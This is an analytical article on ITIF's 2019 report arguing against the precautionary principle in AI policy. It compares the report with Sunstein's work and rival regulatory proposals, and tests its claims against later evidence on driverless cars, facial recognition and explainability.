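# The case against the precautionary principle in AI policy: ITIF's 2019 report and Hodan Omaar's later work

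## Who wrote the 2019 report, and the two principles it compares

*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* is a policy report by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank on technology policy, published it on February 4, 2019. Castro and McLaughlin argue that governments that demand proof of safety before allowing uses of artificial intelligence (AI) will give up more in growth, competitiveness and social progress than they gain in protection. They want governments to encourage AI instead, and to write narrow rules for specific problems if those problems occur.

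When nobody yet knows how dangerous a new technology is, either the people who want to use it must show that it is safe, or the people who want to restrict it must show that it needs restricting. Since the 1970s, environmental lawyers have argued over which side should carry this burden of proof, mostly for chemicals, pollution and crops. Castro and McLaughlin brought the argument to AI. They listed 11 policies they considered too cautious and 10 kinds of damage they expected such policies to do, from slower development to weaker national security.

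### The authors, the funder and Hodan Omaar

In 2019 Castro was vice president of ITIF and director of its Center for Data Innovation, which works on data and AI policy. McLaughlin was a research assistant with a master's degree in communication from Stanford. They thanked two colleagues for comments, including Robert Atkinson, who founded ITIF in 2006. On May 4, 2026, ITIF announced Castro as its new president, replacing Atkinson (ITIF 2026).

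The acknowledgements also thank the Charles Koch Institute for "generous support". The industrialist Charles Koch founded the institute, a nonprofit that backed free-market causes. The money probably does not explain the report's position, since Castro had been making similar arguments for years. In 2015 he and Alan McQuinn, the other colleague thanked in the report, published a guide to what they called the "privacy panic cycle", in which the public becomes afraid of a new technology and the fears then do not come true.

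Hodan Omaar, who did not write the report, restated its argument in 2021 and later applied it to disputes over AI licensing and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. She was working elsewhere when the report came out. She has a degree in economics and mathematics from Edinburgh, and she worked as a crypto-economist in Berlin and a technology risk consultant in London before joining ITIF. The Org's staff directory lists her as leaving Deloitte UK for ITIF in March 2020. That entry is weak evidence for the exact month, but she was at the Center for Data Innovation by December 7, 2020, the date on her report for it, *How the United States Can Increase Access to Supercomputing*. Her most recent piece on ITIF's profile page is dated April 26, 2026, and by the middle of that year both ITIF and the Center described her as a former senior policy manager.

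### Weak and strong precaution

Castro and McLaughlin define the precautionary principle as the idea that if an innovation may carry a risk of harming the public or the environment, its proponents should "bear the burden of proving it will not". If they fail, governments should limit the technology until someone proves it safe. Almost anything "may" carry a risk, so the principle applies easily, and the burden of proof it imposes is heavy.

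Other people mean much less by the term. Cass Sunstein, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, surveyed the definitions in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and found them incompatible. German environmental policy had a precursor, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s, and by the time Sunstein wrote, at least fourteen international documents contained versions of the idea.

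The most familiar version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not put off cost-effective measures against environmental damage merely because the science is still uncertain. The principle does not require anyone to prove that something is safe. A government would not break it by doing nothing because the only available measures were ruinously expensive, or because the damage would be slight and easy to repair.

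A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at the Wingspread centre in Racine, Wisconsin, in January 1998 wanted a stronger principle. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment. It dropped Rio's condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, dropped the reference to cost, and moved the burden of proof onto the proponent of the activity. Sunstein points out that how much this demands depends on what the proponent has to show. A company could perhaps show that its product is safer than whatever people use now, but hardly that it will never hurt anyone.

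Some advocates have asked for something close to the second. In 2002 testimony that Sunstein quotes, Brent Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth told a Senate subcommittee that if an activity risks significant damage and scientists are unsure about the risk, it should be stopped "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

The precautionary principle has a weak version, in which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, and a strong version, in which nobody may use a technology until someone has proved it safe. Sunstein attacks only the strong version and calls the weak one "unobjectionable and important". People buy smoke detectors and fasten seatbelts without expecting a fire or a crash, and he sees no reason for governments to behave differently. He would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat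 stronger evidence public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence regulation.

Castro and McLaughlin define and attack the strong version of the principle. Their definition excludes the weak version, so a reader who knows the principle from the Rio Declaration could accept most of their objections and still support it in that form.

Their use of the label is wider than their definition, however. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose scheme Sunstein adopts, divides the range into four:

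- **Nonpreclusion:** scientific uncertainty about a substantial risk should not rule out regulation.
- **Margin of safety:** regulators should hold an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- **Best available technology:** those who run an activity that might do substantial harm must use the best available technology, unless they can show that it poses no appreciable risk.
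- **Prohibitory:** the law should forbid such an activity, again unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk.

Castro and McLaughlin define the precautionary principle in a prohibitory way, and some of the policies they object to fit that definition. In 2018, for instance, four Minnesota legislators proposed banning autonomous vehicles until they were proven safe. But Castro and McLaughlin also count as precautionary a rule requiring businesses to get express consent before using facial recognition. A business that gets consent can start using the system the same day without proving that it is safe. An argument against the prohibitory version does not automatically apply to such a rule, whose costs and benefits need to be assessed separately.

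Castro and McLaughlin cite Sunstein twice, though his objection to strong precaution differs somewhat from theirs. He rejects it because it leads in no direction, "not because it leads in bad directions." Both regulating and not regulating create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Castro and McLaughlin think the principle leads to fewer useful technologies. They take from Sunstein the point that precaution has its own downsides. Their example is the bans on genetically modified crops, which they blame for higher food prices and lost income among African farmers. The strong version also has academic defenders, such as Sachs (2011), who argues that it can give practical guidance for strengthening American chemical regulation, which he considers underprotective.

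Castro and McLaughlin also differ from Sunstein on nuclear power. Sunstein uses it as one of his examples of the precautionary principle giving no guidance, but Castro and McLaughlin think the principle "makes sense" there because a mistake can be catastrophic. Since they accept this exception, they cannot object to strong precaution in every case. They have to argue that AI is more like the automobile or the Internet than a nuclear reactor, which is a claim about the technology that could turn out to be false.

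### The innovation principle

ITIF's rival principle rests on Castro and McLaughlin's view that the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and pose risks that are modest and "not irreversible". Government should therefore clear the way for new technology and add guardrails where they are needed. They think the market, existing law, and tort law, under which injured people can sue whoever harmed them, will manage the risks most of the time. New regulation is justified only when there is a reasonable expectation that these will not be enough and the potential harm is more than minor. Even then, officials should design the regulation to burden innovators as little as possible, and should prefer penalties for people who do harm over restrictions that also catch harmless uses.

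Castro and McLaughlin call it "completely legitimate" to regulate self-driving cars for safety, for example, and they want the federal road-safety agency to set and enforce minimum standards. They object to keeping the cars off the road to protect drivers' jobs. They also object to requiring perfection, and propose judging the cars by whether they are safer than human drivers.

This position leaves room for regulation, and more of it than "permissionless innovation", a phrase that Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made the title of a book. Thierer would let people try out new technologies and business models without asking permission, unless a critic makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He holds that society can deal with problems later, if any arise. ITIF sets a lower threshold for intervention, a reasonable expectation of harm that is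 more than minor. Castro and McLaughlin also give the state a larger role, including helping workers who lose their jobs to automation, on the Scandinavian model. They distinguish both of their principles from an "almost completely hands-off approach" at the start of the report, and disown "libertarianism" by name at the end.

Castro and McLaughlin's position is still close to Thierer's. They cite his book four times, once for the claim that precaution is driven by hypothetical worst cases. The report's summary is closer to Thierer than its definitions are. In the key takeaways, they write that policymakers "should wait to craft targeted solutions for specific problems if they occur". Under the fuller definition, policymakers would not always have to wait, because an official can reasonably expect, before anyone has been hurt, that markets and courts will fall short. The two formulations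 give much the same advice about harms that show up quickly and that money can repair, but different advice about harms that are slow to appear or impossible to undo. Castro and McLaughlin do not say which formulation governs.

The fuller version of the innovation principle is also compatible with the Rio Declaration. Principle 15 covers threats of serious or irreversible damage, while ITIF bases its presumption on most risks being modest and reversible. Someone could accept both principles and apply each to the kind of risk it addresses. The disagreement would then be about which kind of risk a given use of AI poses.

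### Europe and Elon Musk, 2017 to 2019

In early 2019, AI was not yet a mass consumer product. Castro and McLaughlin cite a survey in which fewer than half of businesses had built any AI capability into their processes. But calls for restraint were already common. In 2017, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a national board to oversee major algorithms, and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies urged the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In its statement launching the report, ITIF described a debate splitting between people who wanted to enable innovation and people who wanted to slow or stop it.

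Castro and McLaughlin's main European example is a resolution on civil law rules for robotics that the European Parliament adopted in 2017. They quote its statement that research and commercialisation of AI and robotics "should be conducted in accordance with the precautionary principle", and take this as a sign that governing bodies were embracing the principle as their report defines it. That may read too much into the phrase. The resolution was a request for legislation, not a law, and the European Commission had explained in 2000 what it meant by precaution. According to Sunstein's summary of that document, precautionary measures should be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures, and based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The Commission also accepted that risk can rarely be reduced to zero. If the Parliament meant the term in that sense,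 it was asking for something much closer to the weak version of the principle.

Castro and McLaughlin more broadly contrast an America that let the Internet grow with a heavy-handed Europe. The contrast may hold for digital technology, where they point to European restrictions on Uber, but it does not describe the two regulatory cultures well overall. Sunstein cites research showing that Europe was more cautious about hormones in beef and the United States was more cautious about mad cow disease, and he doubts that anyone could plausibly rank countries by how precautionary they are.

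In 2017 Elon Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization" and one of the rare cases that needed regulation in advance. Castro and McLaughlin replied that "Musk is completely wrong" and quoted two people from the field in support. Max Versace, chief executive of the robotics company Neurala, compared the odds of a researcher building Skynet, the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films, to those of someone accidentally building the space station out of Lego. Pedro Domingos, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said the *Terminator* scenario had "no chance of coming to pass".

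This is the weakest part of the report, and a lot depends on it. Domingos was dismissing a story in which a machine becomes sentient and subdues mankind with a robot army, but someone can dismiss that story and still think that AI might do catastrophic damage in some other way. Showing that a catastrophe is unlikely is not enough either. Sunstein, who opposes strong precaution, writes that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention", although the expected toll is a single death. To keep AI out of the category where they had put nuclear power, Castro and McLaughlin needed to show that the chance of disaster was negligible or that the disaster would be small, but they offered only two quotations.

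## The report's argument, and how its examples have fared

Castro and McLaughlin argue that precaution has drawbacks and that AI's risks are mostly modest and reversible, so governments should wait and write narrow rules for the harms that appear. They make an exception for nuclear power, so their case for waiting depends on mistakes with AI being easy to correct.

Apart from the two quotations against Musk, their support for that condition comes mainly from older technologies. Around 1900, people in the United States and Europe called on towns to ban cars, some of them to preserve the Sunday stroll. In 1982 a New Jersey town banned pedestrians from using a Walkman while crossing the street. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that radio chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons". The chips were added, and Castro and McLaughlin say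 the tracking that critics feared never happened. But they picked cases in which the fear faded and left out technologies that did serious harm, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. Their examples show that alarm about a new technology can be wrong, but not how often it is.

They are on firmer ground with individual policies. Nobody expects a catastrophe from a delivery robot.

### The 11 policies

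Castro and McLaughlin list 11 policies that governments had adopted or that had some support. Four ban a use of AI, three require permission for it, and four allow it under conditions that Castro and McLaughlin consider unnecessary.

| Type | Policy | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Lethal autonomous weapons | Letter to the United Nations from 116 company founders, 2017 | Larger and faster wars |
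| Ban | Facial recognition in government | Moratorium on police use, sought by the American Civil Liberties Union | Surveillance, biased policing |
| Ban | Autonomous vehicles | Bills and proposals in Minnesota, New York and Chicago | Safety, jobs |
| Ban | Delivery robots | San Francisco's temporary ban on most sidewalks, 2017 | Room for pedestrians, jobs |
| Permission | Major algorithms | Shneiderman's national safety board | Faulty or harmful algorithms |
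| Permission | Autonomous trucks | Temporary permits, recommended by the International Transport Forum | Jobs |
| Permission | Drones | Federal waivers for night flights and flights out of sight | Safety |
| Restriction | Biometric identifiers | Written consent under a 2008 Illinois law | Privacy |
| Restriction | Testing of autonomous vehicles | Paid police supervision in New York | Safety |
| Restriction | Decisions that nobody can explain | European right to information about an algorithm's logic | Bias, lack of accountability |
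| Restriction | Fully automated decisions | European right to human review | Errors without recourse |

Several of these policies are meant to protect jobs rather than guard against an uncertain harm. The taxi owners' association that wanted New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years expected the cars to work safely and put drivers out of business. The proposed truck permits were also meant to protect drivers, by slowing the change and raising money for those who were displaced. Castro and McLaughlin answer that "eliminating jobs" is another phrase for "boosting productivity", and that cheaper goods and higher wages create new work. They may be right, but that is an argument against protectionism, and someone could accept it and still want proof that self-driving trucks are safe.

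Some opposition to autonomous weapons does not depend on uncertainty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called machines with the power to take human lives "morally repugnant", an objection that would apply even if the weapons worked perfectly.

### The ten harms

The ten kinds of damage overlap considerably, and some come from slower, more expensive development. If every state copied New York and charged companies for police supervision of road tests, testing would cost more everywhere. Trials before release would be especially difficult for machine learning, since a system that changes often might need new approval after each change, and startups could least afford the trials. Castro and McLaughlin add that a country that bans driverless cars will miss out on the businesses that grow up around them, which Intel and the research firm Strategy Analytics projected would be worth $7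 trillion by 2050.

Castro and McLaughlin argue that other rules would make AI worse or lead people to use it less. A company that has to explain each decision may choose a simpler, less accurate system, and one that has to offer human review loses much of the speed it gained from AI. They cite a test in which 20 lawyers took an average of 92 minutes to check five non-disclosure agreements and scored 85 percent, while software from the company LawGeex took 26 seconds and scored 94 percent. The test is a poor example of the burden the European rule would impose, because the right to human review covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and checking a contract for risks is not obviously such a decision.

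Half of the ten harms fall on consumers and society: slower growth, fewer products, higher prices, worse service and lost social benefits. For instance, Google switched off a feature in Illinois and Texas that matched users' faces to paintings, because of those states' biometric laws. The report also cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers forecast that AI could raise world output by 14 percent by 2030, and an estimate that driverless cars could save the United States $900 billion a year in crash costs. Castro and McLaughlin write that facial recognition could reduce shoplifting, which they say costs American shops nearly $50 billion a year, but the headline of the *Time* article they cite gives that figure for "shoplifting and other fraud".

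The last harm, lost competitiveness and weaker national security, gets one paragraph about falling behind China and no figures.

Most of these numbers are estimates of how much AI could be worth or how large a problem it might reduce, not of what any of the 11 policies would cost. A law requiring consent for face scans would not forfeit 14 percent of world output, and Castro and McLaughlin do not estimate how much it would forfeit.

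### Where the 30 percent figure comes from

Castro and McLaughlin give one figure for the effect of an actual law. They write that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect on May 25, 2018, cut the market share of small online advertising firms by 30 percent because those firms lacked the resources to comply easily.

Their footnote lists a news article, a working paper on venture investment, and a blog post by Cliqz, a privacy software firm. The number most likely comes from the blog post, which describes a study Cliqz did with Ghostery, another privacy software firm. According to a summary by the marketing publisher WARC, small advertising trackers lost between 18 and 31 percent of their reach in Europe between April and July 2018. Facebook's trackers lost 7 percent, and Google's gained 1 percent.

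A tracker is code from an outside company that runs when someone opens a web page, and its reach is the proportion of page loads on which it appears. The firms' account, Ghostery's *GDPR*, treats reach "as a proxy for market share", but Castro and McLaughlin left out the word "proxy". An advertising firm whose tracker appears on 30 percent fewer page loads has not necessarily lost 30 percent of its sales. That figure is also near the top of the range of declines. The cause is less certain than they imply, too. Ghostery suggested that big companies had more money for compliance, but also that websites might have dropped small vendors to be safe, or that Google might have pressed publishers to use fewer of its rivals.

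Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg later provided better evidence in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), which tracked the outside vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors for European visitors fell by 15 percent. The sites tended to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration rose by 17 percent. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, before Castro and McLaughlin published, but the effect persisted among advertising vendors.

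ITIF's 2019 report was right that the GDPR favoured large advertising firms over small ones. But the 30 percent figure should not be read as lost business, and most of what the study counted was ordinary web tracking, so it is weak evidence about what rules for AI would do.

### The five remedies

Castro and McLaughlin want governments to encourage pilot programmes, help displaced workers, regulate AI sector by sector, hold it to the same standard as people, and penalise operators whose systems do harm.

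They call their system of penalties algorithmic accountability. After something goes wrong, a regulator would ask whether the system injured consumers, whether the operator had controls to check that it worked as intended, and whether the operator corrected the harm. A bank whose software wrongly refused loans would face a heavier penalty if it had never tested the software, and a still heavier one if the refusals had seriously harmed applicants. In her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Omaar (2023) described the same idea as a sliding scale, from little or no penalty for unintentional, harmless acts to a severe penalty for intentional, harmful ones.

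The framework targets the operator, here the bank, rather than the software's developer. The operator decides how to use the system and already has to obey the laws that would apply if a person made the decision, such as those against discrimination in hiring. This makes sense for lending, but it works less well when the fault is in the software and no reasonable test by the operator would have found it. In that case the operator was not negligent, and the regulator cannot penalise anyone else under the framework.

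Another difficulty is that penalties after the fact suit harms that appear quickly and can be repaired. In Castro and McLaughlin's own example of a needless penalty, an Illinois mother sued the amusement park company Six Flags for scanning her son's thumbprint for a season pass. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs like her did not have to show actual harm, which left the company facing damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Under algorithmic accountability, it would owe little or nothing. But if a thief steals the thumbprint years later, the boy cannot get a new one.

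As an example of a pilot programme, the report cites iBorderCtrl, an AI system that Hungary, Latvia and Greece were trying out at their borders. It checked 38 facial gestures for signs of lying, and during the trial it could not stop anyone from crossing.

ITIF's 2019 report accepts more pre-approval by sector regulators than its objections to "Mother may I?" rules suggest. It cites the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as evidence that existing agencies can oversee algorithms, since the FDA had reviewed an AI device for detecting diabetic eye disease before its maker could sell it. The report favors a lighter FDA process and praises the agency's plan to certify trusted developers in advance so that some of their products could skip review. The FDA ended its pilot of this plan in 2022 and concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation.

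### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best test of the 2019 argument, because Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has now run them long enough for researchers to count the crashes. It provides more than half a million rides a week. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or worse.

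*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Figures for human drivers cover only crashes reported to police, so the researchers read accounts of the driverless cars' crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the gap varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles to 35 percent in San Francisco.

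This is strong support for Castro and McLaughlin's objection to bans. New York's taxi owners wanted one that would have lasted until 2067.

Waymo has done worse on freeways, where it began carrying passengers in California in November 2025. It paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the problem (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*), and in late July it began restoring freeway rides. On November 5 three cars drove into another closure, near Burlingame, and in a separate incident a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on November 11. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere for a second time.

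Two more recalls followed, each apparently covering Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) explains that Waymo had already fixed one of the faults, which stopped its cars from obeying police hand signals properly. It had no fix for the other, which involved closed lanes, except to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, with no collisions or injuries.

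Waymo on average passes Castro and McLaughlin's test of being safer than human drivers, but people fairly reliably avoid driving into a lane where others are working. A car can be much safer than a human driver overall but more dangerous to a road crew, and the test does not settle which comparison should count. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars also keep changing, so the safety record from miles already driven may not apply to the cars now on the road.

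California's approach mixes the two principles. The state required a driver behind the wheel during tests from 2014 and dropped the requirement in 2018. Castro and McLaughlin call this more logical than New York's police escorts, and McLaughlin cited it as an example of sensible state regulation in an interview with MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. But California also requires companies to get permits, which is a form of pre-approval, and Waymo built much of its safety record under that system. In November the department acted before anyone was hurt. It will keep Waymo off the freeways until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely, while the city service continues. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as the precautionary principle would, but only for freeways and only after repeated failures.

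### Police facial recognition

In 2019 Castro and McLaughlin mostly cited individual successes as the benefits of facial recognition. Police had used it to identify the man who shot staff at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland, border officers had caught an impostor at Dulles airport, and detectives in Fort Worth were using it to find trafficking victims in online escort advertisements. These are real uses, but a few cases cannot show how often the technology solves crimes that police would not have solved without it.

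Castro and McLaughlin also cite tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which the share of searches that missed a person whose photograph was in the database fell from 4 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. Innocent people have more to fear from false matches, because the software may return the faces that look most like the culprit's even when the culprit is not in the database.

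In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches, after facial recognition software wrongly matched a poor security image to his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. In February 2023, after another false match, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches, and found that police had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a match, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

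The eight cases are probably an undercount, since police often do not disclose that they used the software. Nobody knows how many searches produced these cases, so an error rate cannot be calculated from them.

Castro and McLaughlin had recommended testing for racial and gender bias and setting a high confidence threshold before accepting a match. Those measures would help, but in several of these cases the larger failure was that officers treated a lead as proof. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, its police agreed not to arrest anyone on a match alone. This is the sort of narrow rule Castro and McLaughlin favour, and it lets detectives keep using the technology. But it came four years after Williams's arrest and more than a year after Woodruff's, so she was among the people harmed by waiting for a specific problem to occur before making a rule.

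### Explainability and accuracy

Castro and McLaughlin argue that forcing AI systems to be explainable would often make them less accurate. Their example is Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted schizophrenia and other diseases well, but its developers could not explain how it reached a particular prediction. Castro and McLaughlin accept that explanations can be useful in criminal justice, where there is less market pressure to use good software.

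Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published the best-known objection three months later, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She calls it a myth that a model must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. She argues that simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences. Some American courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin points to a model made of a few if-then rules about age, sex and criminal history that was about as accurate as COMPAS. She adds that people who can read a model can find its mistakes and improve it.

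Omaar did not mention Rudin in her September 2023 Senate testimony. She said it was "well-documented" that a trade-off often exists, and quoted a 2020 paper led by a NIST researcher in support. She then quoted Sofie Goethals and colleagues, who wrote in their 2022 paper, *The Non-linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility*, that "no systematic study" had assessed how far the trade-off exists, how often, or for what kinds of data. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and her recommendation fits the second better. She said Congress should fund research on the trade-off and weigh any transparency rule against the accuracy that might be lost.

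But Goethals and her colleagues wrote that sentence to introduce a systematic study. They compared models on 90 datasets and found a trade-off in 69 percent of them, usually small but in a few cases very large. A rule that all AI must be explainable could therefore do serious harm in a few uses, perhaps including Deep Patient's, and little harm in most others. That supports deciding case by case, as Castro and McLaughlin recommend, but doing so would probably keep many more explainability requirements than they wanted.

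## The case for precaution, and the replies to it

Castro and McLaughlin criticise pre-approval most fully in response to three American proposals for a new federal body. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wanted a safety board, the lawyer Andrew Tutt wanted a regulator modelled on the FDA, and the lawyer Matthew Scherer wanted an agency to certify AI as safe. Castro and McLaughlin treat all three as requiring companies to get permission before they use an algorithm. That is a fair description of parts of Shneiderman's and Tutt's plans, but not of Scherer's.

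### What the three proposals would do

Shneiderman first proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in the journal *PNAS* in November 2016. His slides for a London lecture, *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman 2017), divided the board's work into planning oversight before release, continuous monitoring, and analysis of failures. In a radio interview for Science Friday, *Can you hold an algorithm accountable*, he compared the review before release to a zoning board, and the analysis of failures to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. He meant the board for high-stakes systems. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* gave autopilots and the software that sets stock prices as examples.

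Only the planning stage of Shneiderman's proposal requires approval in advance, and he did not always insist on it. At a 2019 workshop that GeekWire covered, he asked for "a flight data recorder for every algorithm" and suggested that the board might be a team of experts who join other agencies' investigations. Companies would not need permission from such a team.

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a single federal agency with many powers, most of them milder than requiring approval before release. It could write standards, require disclosure, and work out who is liable when one company's algorithm causes harm after another company has modified it. It would also grade algorithms, from programs that follow fixed instructions, through "black boxes" that are hard to predict or explain, to software that improves itself. Tutt expected the "vast majority" of algorithms to escape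 scrutiny. For some of the rest, a company would have to prove before release that its system met a performance standard. The agency could also approve a system for one use only, such as cruise control on highways.

One of his sample standards would be very hard to meet in advance. It would require a self-driving car to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95 percent statistical confidence. Even a car that never had a fatal accident would have to drive about 265 million miles to prove that it met the standard, nearly as many as Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Waymo collected those miles by running a public service, which a regulator would probably have prevented by demanding the proof first.

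Tutt wanted review before release because he thought lawsuits and lost customers would work too slowly. Some algorithms might do long-term harm that is hard to trace to anyone, and others might make rare but grievous mistakes. To people who thought it was too soon to regulate, he replied that "too soon" could become "too late" in "the blink of an eye".

His main evidence comes from the history of drugs. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a medicine mixed with diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and the next year Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. In 1960 another company applied to sell thalidomide. The FDA held up approval for a year, and in that time the drug's harm to unborn children became known. Thalidomide left thousands of children worldwide with severe disabilities, but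 only a handful in the United States.

Thalidomide is a good example of a delay that did far more good than harm. It is less clear that an agency could achieve the same with software, which may change every week. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* takes Tutt's idea seriously but warns of "check-box certification" and industry influence over regulators. Even so, Carpenter (2024) lists several later calls to apply the drug-approval model to the most capable AI models.

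Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed an agency that would certify AI systems, but rejected giving it "FDA-like powers to ban products". Certification would be voluntary. Someone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence. If the system was uncertified, the companies behind it would be liable even if they had been careful, and the victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Applicants would have to run safety tests and hand over their complete source code. New versions of a certified system would get a shorter review, which partly answers Castro and McLaughlin's worry about systems that change often.

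Castro and McLaughlin wrongly list Scherer's plan among policies that make companies "obtain special permission from the government before using AI". His plan relies on tort law, which is one of the forces they trust to manage most risks. He chose tort law because he thought a power to ban would stifle innovation, but he added that an approval system like the FDA's might be necessary if AI "truly poses a catastrophic risk". Castro and McLaughlin make much the same exception for nuclear power.

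### ITIF's four objections

Castro and McLaughlin object first that existing agencies can oversee AI, as the FDA does with medical devices. Tutt had anticipated this objection, writing that the same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and that two agencies might then regulate it differently without learning from each other. Shneiderman (2023) was more open to the idea, asking in *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* whether the FDA or the agencies for securities and communications could take on the work, and whether accounting firms could audit algorithms as they audit company accounts. The FDA is well placed to find a fault in an eye scanner, but it is less likely to notice that banks and employers are using software with the same fault.

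The objection about scope is the best of the four. Shneiderman had conceded that it is hard to say which projects are big enough to review, and Castro and McLaughlin add that an algorithm's code may matter less than how a company uses it. Tutt's grades are vulnerable to this objection because they depend mostly on how predictable an algorithm is, and a black box could recommend films or run a power grid. His performance standards are more promising. He wrote separate ones for cars, stock trading and hiring. Hiring software could not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20 percent. A regulator could begin with a list of uses like these and ignore everything else.

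Castro and McLaughlin also raise a free speech concern. A government body that licensed a social media company's ranking algorithm would influence what people read, and they are right to find that alarming. But licensing surgical robots would not have this effect, so the concern is a reason to exempt only some systems from review.

Finally, Castro and McLaughlin fear that a regulator for algorithms would make people think all algorithms are dangerous, when most do minor things such as recommending films. Tutt makes the same point with the same example, and he would leave those systems alone. Castro and McLaughlin give no evidence that review creates a stigma. It may well reassure people, since FDA review does not seem to make patients avoid medicines.

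### Acting before the evidence is in

Maciej Kuziemski, a policy fellow at the European University Institute, made a more general case for precaution in 2018, in an article that the Gulf Times reprinted from Project Syndicate. He pointed out that forecasts of the jobs automation would destroy ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. He argued that governments cannot wait for science to catch up when facts are that uncertain and the stakes are high, and that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. He wanted to shift responsibility onto the creators of algorithms, partly by requiring them to explain automated decisions. He also hoped that precaution would give less powerful people more influence in debates that corporate interests dominate.

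Kuziemski is right that waiting is also a decision and can turn out badly, but he is much less helpful on which precautions to take. A forecast of anywhere from 1.8 million to 2 billion lost jobs could justify almost any measure, or none.

Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University think innovation versus regulation is a false choice. The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* summarises their white paper, in which they complain that some policymakers treat precaution as Luddism. They cite as a counterexample the European Union's draft AI law, which would have banned a few uses, such as subliminal techniques that could cause harm, while relying on voluntary codes and disclosure for many others.

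Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex goes further in *Innovation principle trap* (2018), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. He argues that innovation can go in different directions, so the useful question is "which way?" rather than whether to innovate. The investigation also cites the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, in which progressively stricter rules led companies to develop safer substitutes.

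The charge of a false choice fits Castro and McLaughlin's picture of two camps, for and against AI, but it fits their definitions less well because the innovation principle allows regulation. Stirling's point is harder for them to answer, because when they add up the harm a restriction would do, they count the products people would lose but not what companies might build instead. The ozone case is encouraging, but regulators there knew which chemicals they wanted to replace, while someone who fears an unidentified harm from AI cannot tell a company what to build instead.

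### Who promoted the innovation principle

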